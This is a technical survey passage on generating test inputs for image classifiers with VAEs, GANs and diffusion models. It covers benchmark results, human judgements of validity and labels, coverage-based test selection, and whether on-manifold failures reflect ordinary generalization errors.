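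Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, intervene in the denoising steps. Their tool, HyNeA, builds on ControlNet, which attaches a second network to a frozen diffusion model. If F is a layer of the original model and G the matching layer of the added network, each layer computes

z′ = F(z) + γ·G(z + c)

where c is a control signal and γ its strength. At γ = 0 the original model runs unchanged. ControlNet learns G from many pairs of images and control signals, so a tester would need examples of the images wanted. HyNeA instead adjusts G separately for each test. It generates an image from random noise, runs the model under test on it, and follows the gradient back through all the denoising steps to make the wanted failure more likely. This needs a lot of memory, because the program has to account for every step at once.

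Weissl and colleagues report that HyNeA found 20% to 100% more relevant failures than earlier generators in about the same time, and that people rated its images up to 90% more realistic.

### VAE, GAN and diffusion under the same search

Tools such as Mimicry and SINVAD differ in both their search and their generative model, so comparing them doesn't show how much the model matters. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) used the same genetic algorithm with VAEs, GANs and diffusion models. The benchmark, which later work calls GIFTBench, covers MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet classes, teddy bear and pizza.

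Each generator had 100 starting points, which were encoded test images for the VAE and random vectors for the GAN and the diffusion model. The GAN also received the class as a label, and the diffusion model received it as a prompt. If the classifier recognised the starting image, the algorithm made 25 altered copies of its latent vector. It kept the ten with the lowest score, which is the classifier's probability for the expected class minus its highest probability for any other class. It then recombined and altered these for up to 250 rounds, stopping as soon as the score fell below zero, meaning the classifier had changed its answer. When a round made no progress, the algorithm doubled the size of the alterations.

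Maryam and colleagues tried two initial sizes, one ten times the other, and these counts are for the larger one. An image counts as valid only if both people who judged it assigned it to one of the available classes.

| Task | Generator | Correct starts, out of 100 | Failures | Valid | Valid, with intended class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 99 | 99 | 73 | 36 |
| MNIST | GAN | 99 | 96 | 67 | 42 |
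| MNIST | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| SVHN | VAE | 66 | 66 | 26 | 8 |
| SVHN | GAN | 84 | 83 | 30 | 15 |
| SVHN | Diffusion | 95 | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 39 | 12 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Teddy bear | VAE | 14 | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Teddy bear | GAN | 85 | 85 | 71 | 23 |
| Teddy bear | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 82 | 46 |
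| Pizza | VAE | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Pizza | GAN | 99 | 99 | 86 | 44 |
| Pizza | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Nearly every search that began with a correct image ended in an apparent failure, so the failure counts are little help in comparing the generators, and the last column is more informative. The GAN did best on both kinds of digit, and the diffusion model did best on photographs. (The paper reports that the diffusion model kept up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but its counts are 37 and 5, a ratio of about seven.) The VAE failed on ImageNet mainly because it reconstructed images badly. The classifier recognised only 14 of 100 teddy bears after the VAE had encoded and decoded them.

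Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger alterations make tests less valid. But on SVHN, the diffusion model produced 15 valid tests of the intended class with the smaller alteration size and only 4 with the larger one. Its poor results on SVHN may therefore be due as much to the alteration size as to the model.

The diffusion model took between 0.96 and 1.95 seconds per image, and the other models between 0.0003 and 0.02 seconds. On CIFAR-10, its searches averaged 14 rounds of 25 images, or about 11 minutes of generation per search, compared with about one second for the GAN. People had to look at 14 of the GAN's images to find one valid test of the intended class, but only two or three of the diffusion model's. Each such test therefore took about 15 seconds to generate with the GAN and about 26 minutes with the diffusion model. Training can be faster for diffusion models.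 The GAN for ImageNet trained for 15 days, while adapting Stable Diffusion to the two classes took half an hour.

Stable Diffusion needed so little training because it had already learned from a much larger dataset, while the VAEs and GANs learned only from the classifier's own training data. Its better photographs may therefore come from the extra data as much as from the diffusion process.

### Tests from written requirements

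RBT4DNN, Mozumder and colleagues' method for testing written requirements, also relies on a pretrained diffusion model, the text-to-image model Flux, which has 12 billion parameters. The tester writes each requirement in terms from a fixed glossary, such as "within 10 metres" and "in the same lane". RBT4DNN labels the training images with these terms to find those that meet a requirement's condition. For driving, a program builds a graph of the vehicles, lanes and traffic lights in each image and reads the terms from it. For animals, a vision-language model answers questions such as whether the animal has feathers. RBT4DNN then fine-tunes Flux on the matching images and prompts it with the condition.

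The fine-tuning trains a small add-on and leaves Flux's own weights unchanged. Training took between 52 and 83 minutes per requirement on average, depending on the dataset. A separate add-on for each requirement worked better than a shared one. Automatic checkers judged that 91.9% of the images met their conditions across 19 requirements for digits, faces and driving. For driving alone, the figure was 82.3%.

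The driving model outputs steering and acceleration from single frames recorded in the CARLA simulator. It passed at least 99.7% of the tests for each of the four steering requirements but failed more often on the three about acceleration. One of these requires the car to slow down for a red or yellow light. The images on which the model failed showed a red light, but far down the road, so the requirement itself needed a distance limit.

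Another requirement is that the car shall accelerate if the light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in its lane. People examined 30 of the failing images and found a vehicle closer than 10 metres in all of them, so the generator had got the distance wrong and the driving model had behaved sensibly. After Mozumder and colleagues removed training frames with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead and fine-tuned again, failures fell from about 11% of tests to 0.1%.

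They report false-positive rates below 11.5% for every requirement they checked, but they divide the false failures by all tests, including those that passed. The green-light requirement has a rate of 11.3% by this measure, although every failure that people examined was false. A developer reviewing the failures needs to know what share of them are real.

A further study on ImageNet tested whether three classifiers labelled images of insects as some kind of insect. Most of the images that all three got wrong were labelled as flowers, including one of a moth on a daisy. "Daisy" is a fair answer for that image, so part of the problem is that the dataset allows only one label per image.

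### Driving, object detection and text

DeepRoad, an earlier tool for testing driving systems, used a GAN to change the weather in road images. Like RBT4DNN, it generates single frames. Testing a system that reacts to motion would require generating video or whole scenarios, in which each frame is consistent with the previous one and with what the car has just done.

HyNeA also tests object detectors, which can return thousands of candidate objects per image. It uses only the five most confident ones, because any single detection would barely change a loss averaged over thousands.

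For text, Merabishvili and colleagues suggest that a language model's temperature, which controls how often it picks less likely words, could play the same role as truncation, but they leave this to future work. A latent search for prompts would also need a space in which nearby points decode to similar prompts. Robinson and colleagues' results on token embeddings are a reason to check this first, although those results concern single tokens, and a space of whole prompts might be smoother.

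### Generators trained on the web

A VAE trained on the classifier's own data represents the distribution that the classifier learned, whereas Flux was trained on a very large general collection of images. Mozumder and colleagues prompted Flux, without fine-tuning it, for the view from a camera behind a car's windscreen. The images fitted the description, but the camera height varied between them, and cars drove in directions that did not match the training frames.

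They measured this mismatch in two ways. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) compares features of real and generated images, like FID, but works better on small samples. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how often each glossary term applies in the two sets. Both are close to zero when the sets match. These are averages over the requirements for each dataset:

| Dataset | KID, prompt only | KID, fine-tuned | Divergence, prompt only | Divergence, fine-tuned |
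|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.238 | 0.043 | 0.228 | 0.018 |
| Driving frames | 0.176 | 0.038 | 0.196 | 0.035 |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | 0.095 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.040 |

Fine-tuning made a large difference for digits and simulated roads but little for faces. Mozumder and colleagues suggest the reason is that Flux's training data already included many real faces. A tester therefore can't assume that a good general-purpose generator will work well for a specialised domain, such as runway images or medical scans.

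The tester has to establish what the model is for before deciding how far to fine-tune the generator, because fine-tuning brings the generator closer to the training data, which may differ from what the deployed model will receive. All the driving frames, for example, came from one simulated town. A model meant for real roads may be better tested on realistic photographs, which the generator would be less likely to produce after fine-tuning on those frames. If the model will only drive in the simulator, such photographs are not valid inputs, and a wrong turn on one does not count as a failure.

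Pretraining can also help testers generate kinds of input that the classifier's training data lack. A model trained on web data may be able to draw a crossed seven even if the classifier's training data contain none, but the tester has to think to ask for one. Because the prompts determine how often each kind of image appears, the failure rate on these tests doesn't estimate the failure rate in use.

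A more direct remedy would be to fine-tune on images from the deployed camera. This may not require many images, since some of RBT4DNN's add-ons were trained on fewer than 300.

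## The correct label and human judgements of realism

A generated image can serve as a test only if there is a correct answer to compare the model's output with. Software engineers call the source of that answer a test oracle. Realism alone doesn't provide the answer. Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one to which a person can confidently assign a label from the task's domain, and they point out that an edited picture of a dog can look very unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal. Conversely, one of the altered power-grid photographs that Ghobari and colleagues studied shows snow so thick that even an expert could not find defects in the equipment. Real snowstorms can look like that, but nobody could say what the correct output would be.

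### Where the labels come from

Testers take the label from the class given to a conditional generator, from a seed image, from disagreement between models, or from people.

With a conditional generator, the class that the tester requests serves as the correct label, so the label is wrong whenever the generator draws something else. Even a low rate of such mistakes matters, because they are overrepresented among the reported failures. Suppose a generator draws the requested digit 99% of the time and some other clear digit the rest of the time, and the classifier reads 99% of clear digits correctly. Out of 10,000 images, the classifier misreads about 99 of the 9,900 correctly drawn digits. It also correctly reads about 99 of the 100 wrongly drawn digits, which are counted as failures because their labels are wrong. Half the reported failures are then the generator's mistakes. If the classifier's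 accuracy improves to 99.9%, that share rises to about 91%. Riccio and Tonella cite a similar pattern for validity in one of their earlier experiments, where failures found on a good model were more likely to be invalid than those found on a poor one.

Tools that alter an existing image reuse its label, on the assumption that the change is too small to affect the class. This is fairly safe for faint changes to pixels but less safe in a latent space, where a short step can close the top of a 4 and make it look like a 9.

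In the benchmark by Maryam and colleagues, many valid failures no longer showed the intended class. With the larger alterations, the share that still did ranged, depending on the task, from 31% to 75% for the VAE (labels from seed images), 23% to 63% for the GAN (requested classes) and 18% to 86% for the diffusion model (prompts). Each label source was used with a different generator, so these figures don't rank the sources, but none of them was reliable.

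Testers can find disagreements between models without labels, but a disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) steered a diffusion model towards images that two digit classifiers labelled differently, each with more than 90% confidence, and asked people which digit they saw. People chose the digit predicted by either of two convolutional networks, a small VGG and CORnet-Z, nearly 60% of the time, but the digit predicted by a simpler multi-layer perceptron about 30% of the time. The perceptron was as accurate on MNIST as the VGG (98.3% against 98.2%), so a tester can't settle a disagreement by trusting the model with the better test score. Testing for disagreement also misses errors that both models make, which is a real risk when they have learned from the same data.

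That leaves people, who are slower and don't always agree.

### A digit between 4 and 9

Suppose a conditional VAE, given the label 4, generates a digit whose top is almost closed. The classifier gives a probability of 0.52 to 9 and 0.46 to 4. Of ten people, five see a 4 and five see a 9.

The generator's label is 4, so the classifier's output of 9 counts as a failure. If the same pixels had come from altering a real 9, the image would have inherited the label 9 and the classifier would have passed. Comparing the output with a second classifier's would flag the image if the second classifier outputs 4, but not if it also outputs 9. One person shown the image is equally likely to see a 4 or a 9. A tester who shows it to two people, and keeps it only if both see a 4, will still keep it a quarter of the time. Three people choosing between the two digits will always produce a majority, which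 hides how evenly people are split.

The image has no single correct label, so neither 4 nor 9 is an error.

Searches near a decision boundary produce many images that people find ambiguous. If the classifier's boundary between 4 and 9 lies where people's does, every image on it is ambiguous to people. This seems to be roughly the case for Mimicry's MNIST images, in which people saw the original digit and the target digit about equally often. A boundary search is more informative where the classifier's boundary is in the wrong place, and only human judgements can show where that is.

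How often people disagree about a generated digit depends heavily on which two digits it was meant to resemble. Wei and colleagues recruited 400 participants online and dropped 154 who did badly on check images, which left 116,715 answers about 19,943 generated digits. They counted an image as a split if at least 80% of the answers named one of the two intended digits and each of the two got at least 10%. More than 35% of the images met this standard for each of the pairs 4 and 9, 1 and 7, and 1 and 2, compared with fewer than 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. The standard is easy to meet, because each image got only about six answers and a single answer is enough to reach 10%. Some splits will be due to misclicks, but the differences between pairs are too large for misclicks to explain.

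A tester can discard ambiguous images or use them to check whether the classifier's probabilities match the spread of human answers. A classifier that gives 9 a probability of 0.999 when half of people see a 4 is overconfident, whichever digit the writer meant. Wei and colleagues measured how well a VGG network's uncertainty matched people's disagreement across their images, using a rank correlation where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.08 for the ordinary network and 0.74 after they trained it further on human answers. They had generated the images to make classifiers uncertain or give conflicting answers, which may have lowered the first figure.

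### What people made of SINVAD's images

Kang and colleagues ran a human study to support their claim that the 2024 version of SINVAD searches a space of realistic images, but they did not ask people how realistic the images were. They reasoned that a search confined to realistic images can reach the classifier's decision boundary only by making an image that confuses people too, whereas a search over raw pixels can fool the classifier without changing what a person sees.

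They took 100 real images each from MNIST and from EMNIST's handwritten letters. From each one they made three boundary images: one with SINVAD and two with standard adversarial attacks, FGSM and Carlini–Wagner. About 300 participants per dataset rated 33 images each, scoring from 1 to 5 how much an image resembled its original class and how much it resembled the class across the boundary. The confusion score is

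5 − |target rating − source rating|

An image rated 5 for "7" and 1 for "9" scores 1, and an image rated 3 for both scores 5.

SINVAD's images were the most confusing in 55% of the MNIST comparisons and 58% of the EMNIST ones, where chance would give 25%. The difference in scores between SINVAD and FGSM, the next most confusing method, was statistically significant, with a small to medium effect size. People also spent a little longer on SINVAD's digits than on real ones (7.2 seconds compared with 6.1).

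Random static would score high on confusion as well, because it resembles neither class. To rule this out, Kang and colleagues added the two ratings together and called the sum acceptability. It hardly varied:

| Images | Digits (MNIST) | Letters (EMNIST) |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 6.24 | 6.44 |
| SINVAD | 6.12 | 6.55 |
| FGSM | 6.15 | 6.38 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 6.24 | 6.49 |

Static that people rated 1 for both classes would score 2, so SINVAD's images are clearly not static, but the sum can't show much more than that. It doesn't detect unrealistic noise, since digits with adversarial noise scored as high as real ones. A participant who couldn't make out the image and ticked the middle of both scales would also give it a 6.

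The study is good evidence that SINVAD changes what people see, which pixel attacks mostly do not. For a tester who wants to count failures, this is a drawback, because the more an image confuses people, the less reason there is to call the classifier wrong. (A few of the real images were the most confusing in their group, so held-out test sets contain some doubtful labels too.)

### Five generators compared

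Riccio and Tonella compared DeepXplore, DLFuzz and SINVAD with two other tools, Feature Perturbations and DeepJanus, and asked people what they saw in the generated images. Feature Perturbations alters the internal features of a GAN while it generates an image. DeepJanus redraws a digit as vector graphics and moves the control points of its curves. For both MNIST and SVHN, each tool had to generate 100 images that a classifier misclassified, always starting from the digit 5.

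The researchers recruited 220 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and two of them judged each image. Participants chose one of the ten digits or "not a handwritten digit" (for SVHN, "not a house number"), so a single answer gave both the validity and the label. Each survey included an easy question to catch people who weren't paying attention. The researchers dropped images on which the two assessors disagreed about validity. The last column of the table is the product of the other three, which is the number of failures, out of 100 reported, that people confirmed.

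| Dataset | Generator | Assessors agreed | Valid, of those | Label kept, of valid | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 93% | 81% | 92% | 69 |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 99% | 100% | 99% | 98 |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 96% | 100% | 58% | 56 |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 94% | 99% | 54% | 50 |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 96% | 100% | 93% | 89 |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 68% | 77% | 79% | 41 |
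| SVHN | DLFuzz | 73% | 96% | 50% | 35 |
| SVHN | SINVAD | 74% | 90% | 9% | 6 |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 75% | 81% | 46% | 28 |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 76% | 61% | 9% | 4 |

Nearly all of SINVAD's house-number images were readable, but nearly all of them no longer showed the original 5. They would have passed a check for realism alone. Riccio and Tonella think the digits probably changed because SINVAD, unlike Feature Perturbations, doesn't keep the generator's internal values within the range seen in training.

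DLFuzz kept the label on MNIST because it barely changes the image, but these small changes also limit what it can find. Methods that create new digits lose the label, so a tester has to give up some novelty to get reliable labels.

On ImageNet, each tool made 20 images of pizza. People confirmed 20 failures from Feature Perturbations, 19 from DLFuzz, 17 from DeepXplore and 5 from SINVAD. Each task used one class and each image had two assessors, so the percentages could change considerably in a repeat, though the gap between 98% and 6% would not disappear.

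Maryam and colleagues repeated this design in 2024 with 364 participants. Most studies since then have been smaller, like the one by Merabishvili and colleagues in 2026, or have used judges closer to the work. *XMutant* (2025), which describes another test generator, had people name the digit in failing MNIST images and used the same answer to score both validity and label. It describes human validation of text, such as altered film reviews, as subjective and prone to inconsistency. For RBT4DNN, Mozumder and colleagues had co-authors judge random samples independently and then combined their verdicts. They explain that a program could not check the images because there was no precise specification to check them against. Judges who know what a generator was meant to draw may be more lenient than strangers.

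### Automatic validators against people

Riccio and Tonella also compared people's verdicts with those of two automatic validators. One, which they call DAIV, is the VAE check that Dola and colleagues had used to find 42% of generated tests invalid. The other, SelfOracle, also uses a VAE but sets its threshold from ordinary data alone. The validators agreed with people on 78% of images overall, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match.

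On MNIST and SVHN, accepting every image would have matched human judgements better than either validator did. People accepted an average of 96% of each tool's MNIST images, while DAIV agreed with them on 67% and SelfOracle on 83%. On SVHN, people accepted 81%, while DAIV agreed with them on 70% and SelfOracle on 76%. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, so their 87% agreement is the share that people accepted.

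The validators' individual errors are worse than the averages suggest. Both validators accepted all 19 MNIST images that people rejected. All but one of these came from DeepXplore, whose lighting change turned some digits almost entirely white or black. A VAE can probably redraw such nearly plain images easily. DAIV also rejected 138 MNIST images that people accepted, including 59 of DLFuzz's, so the figure of 42% was probably too high by human standards. On SVHN, DAIV rejected all of DeepJanus's images, readable or not.

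A validator can instead learn from human verdicts. Wei and colleagues asked a separate group of people "Is this image a digit?" about nearly 20,000 generated images, and 276 participants remained after exclusions. They trained a small network to predict the share who would say yes, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the human scores. This addresses validity more directly than reconstruction error does, but it took about seven answers per image, there is no reason to expect it to work on house numbers, and, like the other validators, it doesn't check whether the label is right.

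### Correcting a failure count

A reported failure can turn out to be an unreadable image, an ambiguous one, a clear image that the model classified correctly, or a genuine error. Only the genuine errors should count. If a tool reports N failures, the tester can draw n of them at random and have several people label each one without seeing the intended class or the model's output. Let f be the number on which people agree on a class and the model's output differs from it. The corrected count is

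N × f / n

Suppose a tool reports 5,000 failures and people confirm 60 out of a sample of 200. The estimated number of real failures is then 1,500, or between about 1,200 and 1,800 after allowing for sampling error.

The model's output should be compared with the class that people see in the generated image, not with the intended class. If a seed image of a 5 turns into a clear 6 and the model outputs 8, the label has changed but the model is still wrong. Riccio and Tonella count only images that kept their label, so their figures may exclude a few such failures.

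Testers need to report unresolved images separately. For SINVAD on SVHN, people confirmed 6 failures out of 100 and disagreed about the validity of 26 more images, so between 6 and 32 images kept their label. To estimate a failure rate, testers also have to sample the tests that the model passed, since some of those will be unreadable or mislabelled too.

A tester can't use the share of failures that people confirmed in one study to correct the failure count in another. For SINVAD, that share fell from 56% to 6% between two sets of digits, even though the tool and procedure were the same. Nobody labelled the thousands of failures reported for Latte and CIT4DNN, and those counts can't be corrected from these tables.

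### Confirming a label or choosing one

For digits, the recorded times don't support Byun and colleagues' claim that confirming a proposed label saves effort. Their yes-or-no checks took about 1.7 seconds per digit. When Wei and colleagues asked people to pick one of ten digits, most answers took between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. The set-ups were different, and neither group timed both tasks on the same images. Still, choosing among ten familiar symbols is probably not much harder than saying yes or no.

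With a thousand classes, offering people fewer answers should save effort, and researchers have used short menus as a compromise. For ImageNet, Riccio and Tonella offered four answers: the expected class, the class the model had predicted, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects". Maryam and colleagues offered the expected class and the eight classes the model predicted most often, along with the same two general answers.

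A yes-or-no check also gives less information than a full label. If someone rejects the label 4, the tester doesn't know whether the image is a 9, which the model may have classified correctly, a 6 that the model also got wrong, or a scribble. A full label would separate these cases and let the tester keep the 6 as a test. People may also be more willing to accept "4" for an ambiguous shape when the question suggests it.

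People save more effort by checking only the images on which the model's output differs from the intended label. How much they save depends on how many of those images are real failures. On MNIST, nearly every failure DLFuzz reported was genuine. On SVHN, people had to examine about 17 of SINVAD's images for each failure they confirmed. A classifier that is 95% accurate gets one in 20 real house numbers wrong, so labelling new photographs would have found failures almost as quickly.

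## Whether these tests reveal failures that standard testing misses

Manifold-based testing is worth the extra effort only if it finds failures that easier methods miss. Suppose a classifier classifies a generated image as a 9, and people confirm that it is clearly a 4. The failure is genuine, but the tester might have found the same weakness by labelling a few hundred more real digits.

### What would count as evidence

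A convincing study would show four things:

1. The failures are valid, meaning that people agree on the correct output and the model gives a different one.
2. A held-out test set that cost as much to build does not reveal the same weaknesses.
3. The failures come from several distinct faults and are not hundreds of examples of one.
4. The model also fails on real inputs with the same features.

Generating tests can find failures faster than labeling new real data. The Minnesota group's random sampling took 3.1 seconds of computing and checking for each accepted MNIST failure. The classifier got about one real validation image in 118 wrong, so at 1.7 seconds per label a person would need about 200 seconds to find a failure among new real digits, even if collecting the digits took no time. On Fashion-MNIST, a failure took 3.5 seconds to find with generated images and would take about 27 with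 real ones. But the generated failures may be of kinds that standard testing already found. If the errors on the held-out set already include several 4s with nearly closed tops, generating a thousand more adds little.

Because a network's faults can't be counted directly, Byun and colleagues estimate them by retraining the model with a test suite added to its training data and measuring how well it then performs. Retraining on a suite whose failures all have one cause should improve the model less than retraining on a suite of the same size whose failures have many causes.

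Checking a finding against real data also requires a comparison group. Suppose generated tests suggest that a model misreads crossed sevens. If it misreads 15 of 50 real crossed sevens and 1 of 100 plain ones, the real data support the finding. The 15 errors alone would not be enough, because the model might misread all sevens that often.

### Selecting tests from a large pool

The Minnesota comparison of coverage criteria used only labelled real or corrupted images, so it avoids most doubts about validity. It tests whether manifold coverage is a good way to select existing tests, and it does not generate new ones.

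Byun and colleagues trained three kinds of network on each of three tasks, for a total of nine models. The networks were LeNet, a small early design, and the larger Network-in-Network and ResNet-32. The pools of candidate tests held 90,500 digits, 88,000 small colour photographs and 55,262 road images for predicting a steering angle. For each coverage criterion, the researchers went through the pool in the same random order and kept only the tests that raised coverage under that criterion.

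They also tried ranking the pool by the model's uncertainty. For a classifier that gives class c the probability p_c, the uncertainty is

−Σ p_c log p_c, added up over the classes.

Two classes at 0.98 and 0.02 score about 0.10, and two classes at 0.5 each score about 0.69. For steering, they used dropout to measure how much the predicted angle varied. These are the percentages of selected tests that failed:

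| Task and model | Random | Manifold, k = 5 | Manifold, k = 6 | Surprise | Ranking alone | Ranking, then manifold, k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 11.0 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 20.7 | 41.0 | 27.2 |
| MNIST, Network-in-Network | 11.5 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 24.4 | 31.0 | 24.7 |
| MNIST, ResNet-32 | 11.0 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 26.6 | 40.9 | 28.9 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 11.4 | 11.7 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 24.5 | 23.2 |
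| CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network | – | 11.4 | 11.2 | 15.5 | 37.2 | 34.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 11.2 | 11.3 | 11.6 | 17.8 | 43.3 | 40.2 |
| Steering, LeNet | 16.0 | 34.5 | 46.7 | – | 65.6 | 51.7 |
| Steering, Network-in-Network | 17.4 | 50.0 | 65.0 | – | 78.3 | 68.6 |
| Steering, ResNet-32 | 17.1 | 30.9 | 40.0 | – | 55.7 | 41.0 |

(The published random figure for CIFAR-10 with Network-in-Network is 1.1, a tenth of its neighbours and probably a misprint. The surprise column is the coarser of two versions, and there are no surprise figures for steering.)

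Manifold coverage found about a third fewer failures than random selection on digits, about as many on CIFAR-10, and roughly two to four times as many on steering. Byun and colleagues point out that the steering pool came from a new environment, where criteria that reward novelty relative to the training data do well. On digits, failures that look alike may share a cell of the grid, and the filter keeps only one test per cell.

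Ranking by uncertainty alone found the most failures for all nine models. Filtering the ranked tests by manifold coverage lowered the share of failures every time, because the filter drops uncertain tests that fall in an already filled cell. In an earlier experiment described in Byun's thesis, the top 20% of ranked inputs contained 80% of the failures. Ranking requires rerunning the model on the whole pool after each retraining, and it doesn't measure how complete a test suite is. But running a model takes little effort compared with labelling, so for a tester with a large unlabelled pool, ranking is a better baseline than random selection for judging a new method.

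The percentages are less trustworthy than the order within each row. A model should fail on a random suite about as often as it does on the test data, but LeNet got 31.1% of the CIFAR-10 test data wrong and failed only 11.4% of the random suite.

### Balance and retraining

A suite of failures may contain mostly one or two classes. A balance score of 1 means that a suite has the same label proportions as the training data. Ranking lowered the score of LeNet's digit suite from 0.978 to 0.835, and adding manifold coverage with k = 5 raised it to 0.904. The same addition improved the balance of ranked suites for seven of the nine models, so combining the two methods helps a tester who wants variety as well as failures.

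Byun and colleagues tested how well each criterion's suites repair a model. They set aside two thirds of each pool for evaluation, selected 1,000 tests from the rest, added them to the training data and trained for 20 more epochs. Without ranking, manifold coverage gave the digit ResNet an accuracy of 98.9% or 99.1%, depending on k, compared with 99.4% for random tests and 99.5% for surprise. On the digit Network-in-Network, manifold coverage gave 98.7% and 98.8%, which was better than random selection (98.4%) but worse than surprise (99.2%). The steering ResNet's average error was 0.057 after random tests, 0.052 or 0.049 after manifold coverage, and 0.045 to 0.049 after the neuron-based criteria.

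On average, manifold coverage helped retraining less than criteria based on the network's internals. Most of the differences are small, and each figure appears to come from a single run. On CIFAR-10, LeNet scored 93.7% after retraining with each suite, though its accuracy on the test data had been 68.9%. A thousand extra images are very unlikely to have raised accuracy that much, so the scores may not be comparable, and we can't tell from them how much retraining helped.

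The retraining results also show that the number of failures is a poor measure of the number of faults. When the LeNet digit tests were selected by ranking, 41% failed, compared with 11% when they were selected at random, but retraining on either suite brought the model to 99.0% accuracy. Byun and colleagues suspect that many of the failures had the same cause.

### Does higher coverage predict more failures?

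Dola and colleagues report an almost perfect correlation between input distribution coverage and failures. For each useful latent coordinate, they built 20 test suites. The first held the test images from the lowest of 20 intervals, the second added the images from the next interval, and the last held the whole test set. They compared coverage with the number of images each model got wrong. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together, was between 0.99 and 1 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. It was 1 on ImageNet, where they shrank the images to 32 × 32 for the VAE.

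This result was nearly certain in advance, because each suite contains the one before it and so neither number can fall. The number of images that show a 3 would correlate with coverage almost as well. A real test would compare suites of equal size but different coverage, as the Minnesota experiment did with its own criterion. The curves do show that failures kept appearing as new intervals were added, so the models' errors were spread along the latent coordinates rather than bunched at one end.

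Mutation testing comes closer to counting faults because the tester introduces them deliberately. Dola and colleagues used DeepCrime, a tool that can corrupt a network's training in 24 ways. The method takes so much computation that they left out CIFAR-10. The original DeepCrime study required training an average of 2,680 models for each dataset.

The mutation scores are mixed evidence on whether suites with higher coverage detect more faults. On MNIST, the suite with the lowest coverage also had the lowest score, and on Fashion-MNIST, the whole test set had the highest coverage and the highest score. But the Fashion-MNIST clothing images covered more combinations than the footwear and bag images and detected fewer faults. The left-leaning MNIST digits already scored 100%, so the whole MNIST set could not score higher despite its much higher coverage. The comparison includes only a handful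 of suites, which differ in many ways besides coverage.

Dola and colleagues point out that DeepCrime's faults are not tied to particular features, so a varied suite has no special advantage in detecting them. They suggest planting faults by removing training images that have a certain combination of latent features. Only a suite containing that combination could then expose the faulty model. This would imitate the missing crossed sevens well. But it would favour their measure if the same VAE defined both the faults and the coverage, so planting the faults using features that people have labelled would be a fairer test.

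### Failures on the manifold as ordinary errors

A theoretical argument links generated failures to real accuracy. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, separate two kinds of adversarial example by whether the altered image stays on the data manifold. Let x̃ be an altered version of an image whose label is y, and let f be the classifier. The image x̃ is an on-manifold adversarial example if

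f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y|x̃) > p(y′|x̃) for every other class y′

where p comes from the real data distribution. In words, y is still the most probable label, and the classifier gives another.

Test error is an average over the data distribution. Inputs off the manifold have zero probability under that distribution, so mistakes on them don't affect the average. Mistakes on the manifold are ordinary generalization errors, because those inputs can occur in use.

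To test this, Stutz and colleagues built FONTS, a dataset whose manifold they knew, from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, with random shifts, shears, scalings and rotations. For EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA's faces, they approximated the manifold by training a separate VAE-GAN (a VAE combined with a GAN's discriminator) for each class.

They first attacked the pixels directly, allowing each value to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On FONTS, the closest point on the manifold to the attacked image was almost always the original image. The attack had therefore moved almost straight off the surface. They then attacked the latent coordinates z instead, looking for a change ζ that solves

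maximise loss(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with no coordinate of ζ above 0.3 in size

where dec is the decoder. These attacks changed things like the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover, and successes were much harder to find.

The main experiment varied the amount of training data from 250 to 40,000 images, with five classifiers at each size. As test error fell, the latent attack succeeded less often. The link was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where Stutz and colleagues think the VAE-GANs produced failures not close enough to real errors. The pixel attack's success rate barely changed with test error, except in networks trained on such attacks.

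This is good evidence that latent failures are related to real accuracy, which pixel attacks mostly are not. But it is also evidence against manifold-based tests finding a separate class of failure. If a latent failure is an ordinary generalization error, a large enough held-out set would contain others like it. Generating tests would then help by finding such errors sooner, or by finding rare ones that a held-out set of practical size would miss.

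### Why a search nearly always finds something

A search can also find failures close to most images even when the model is accurate. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* that, for a simple synthetic dataset, any model's error rate sets an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error. On such data, even a small amount of ordinary test error makes a model vulnerable to small changes.

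A similar result holds for the standard normal distribution that VAEs are trained to match. If the model fails on a region containing 1% of the probability, at least half of all latent points lie within a distance of 2.33 of that region, whatever its shape and the number of dimensions. Two random points in 32 dimensions are about 8 apart, so a failure is usually close by comparison. A tool that finds a failure for every seed image may therefore be rediscovering the 1% error already measured on the held-out set.

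### Objections to the on-manifold argument

The definition relies on the true label probabilities p(y|x̃), which are unknown for photographs. Stutz and colleagues instead assume that a decoder trained on one class will produce only images of that class. On CelebA, most of the altered faces were not very realistic. The learned manifold differs from the real one, so a failure on it is not necessarily a generalization error.

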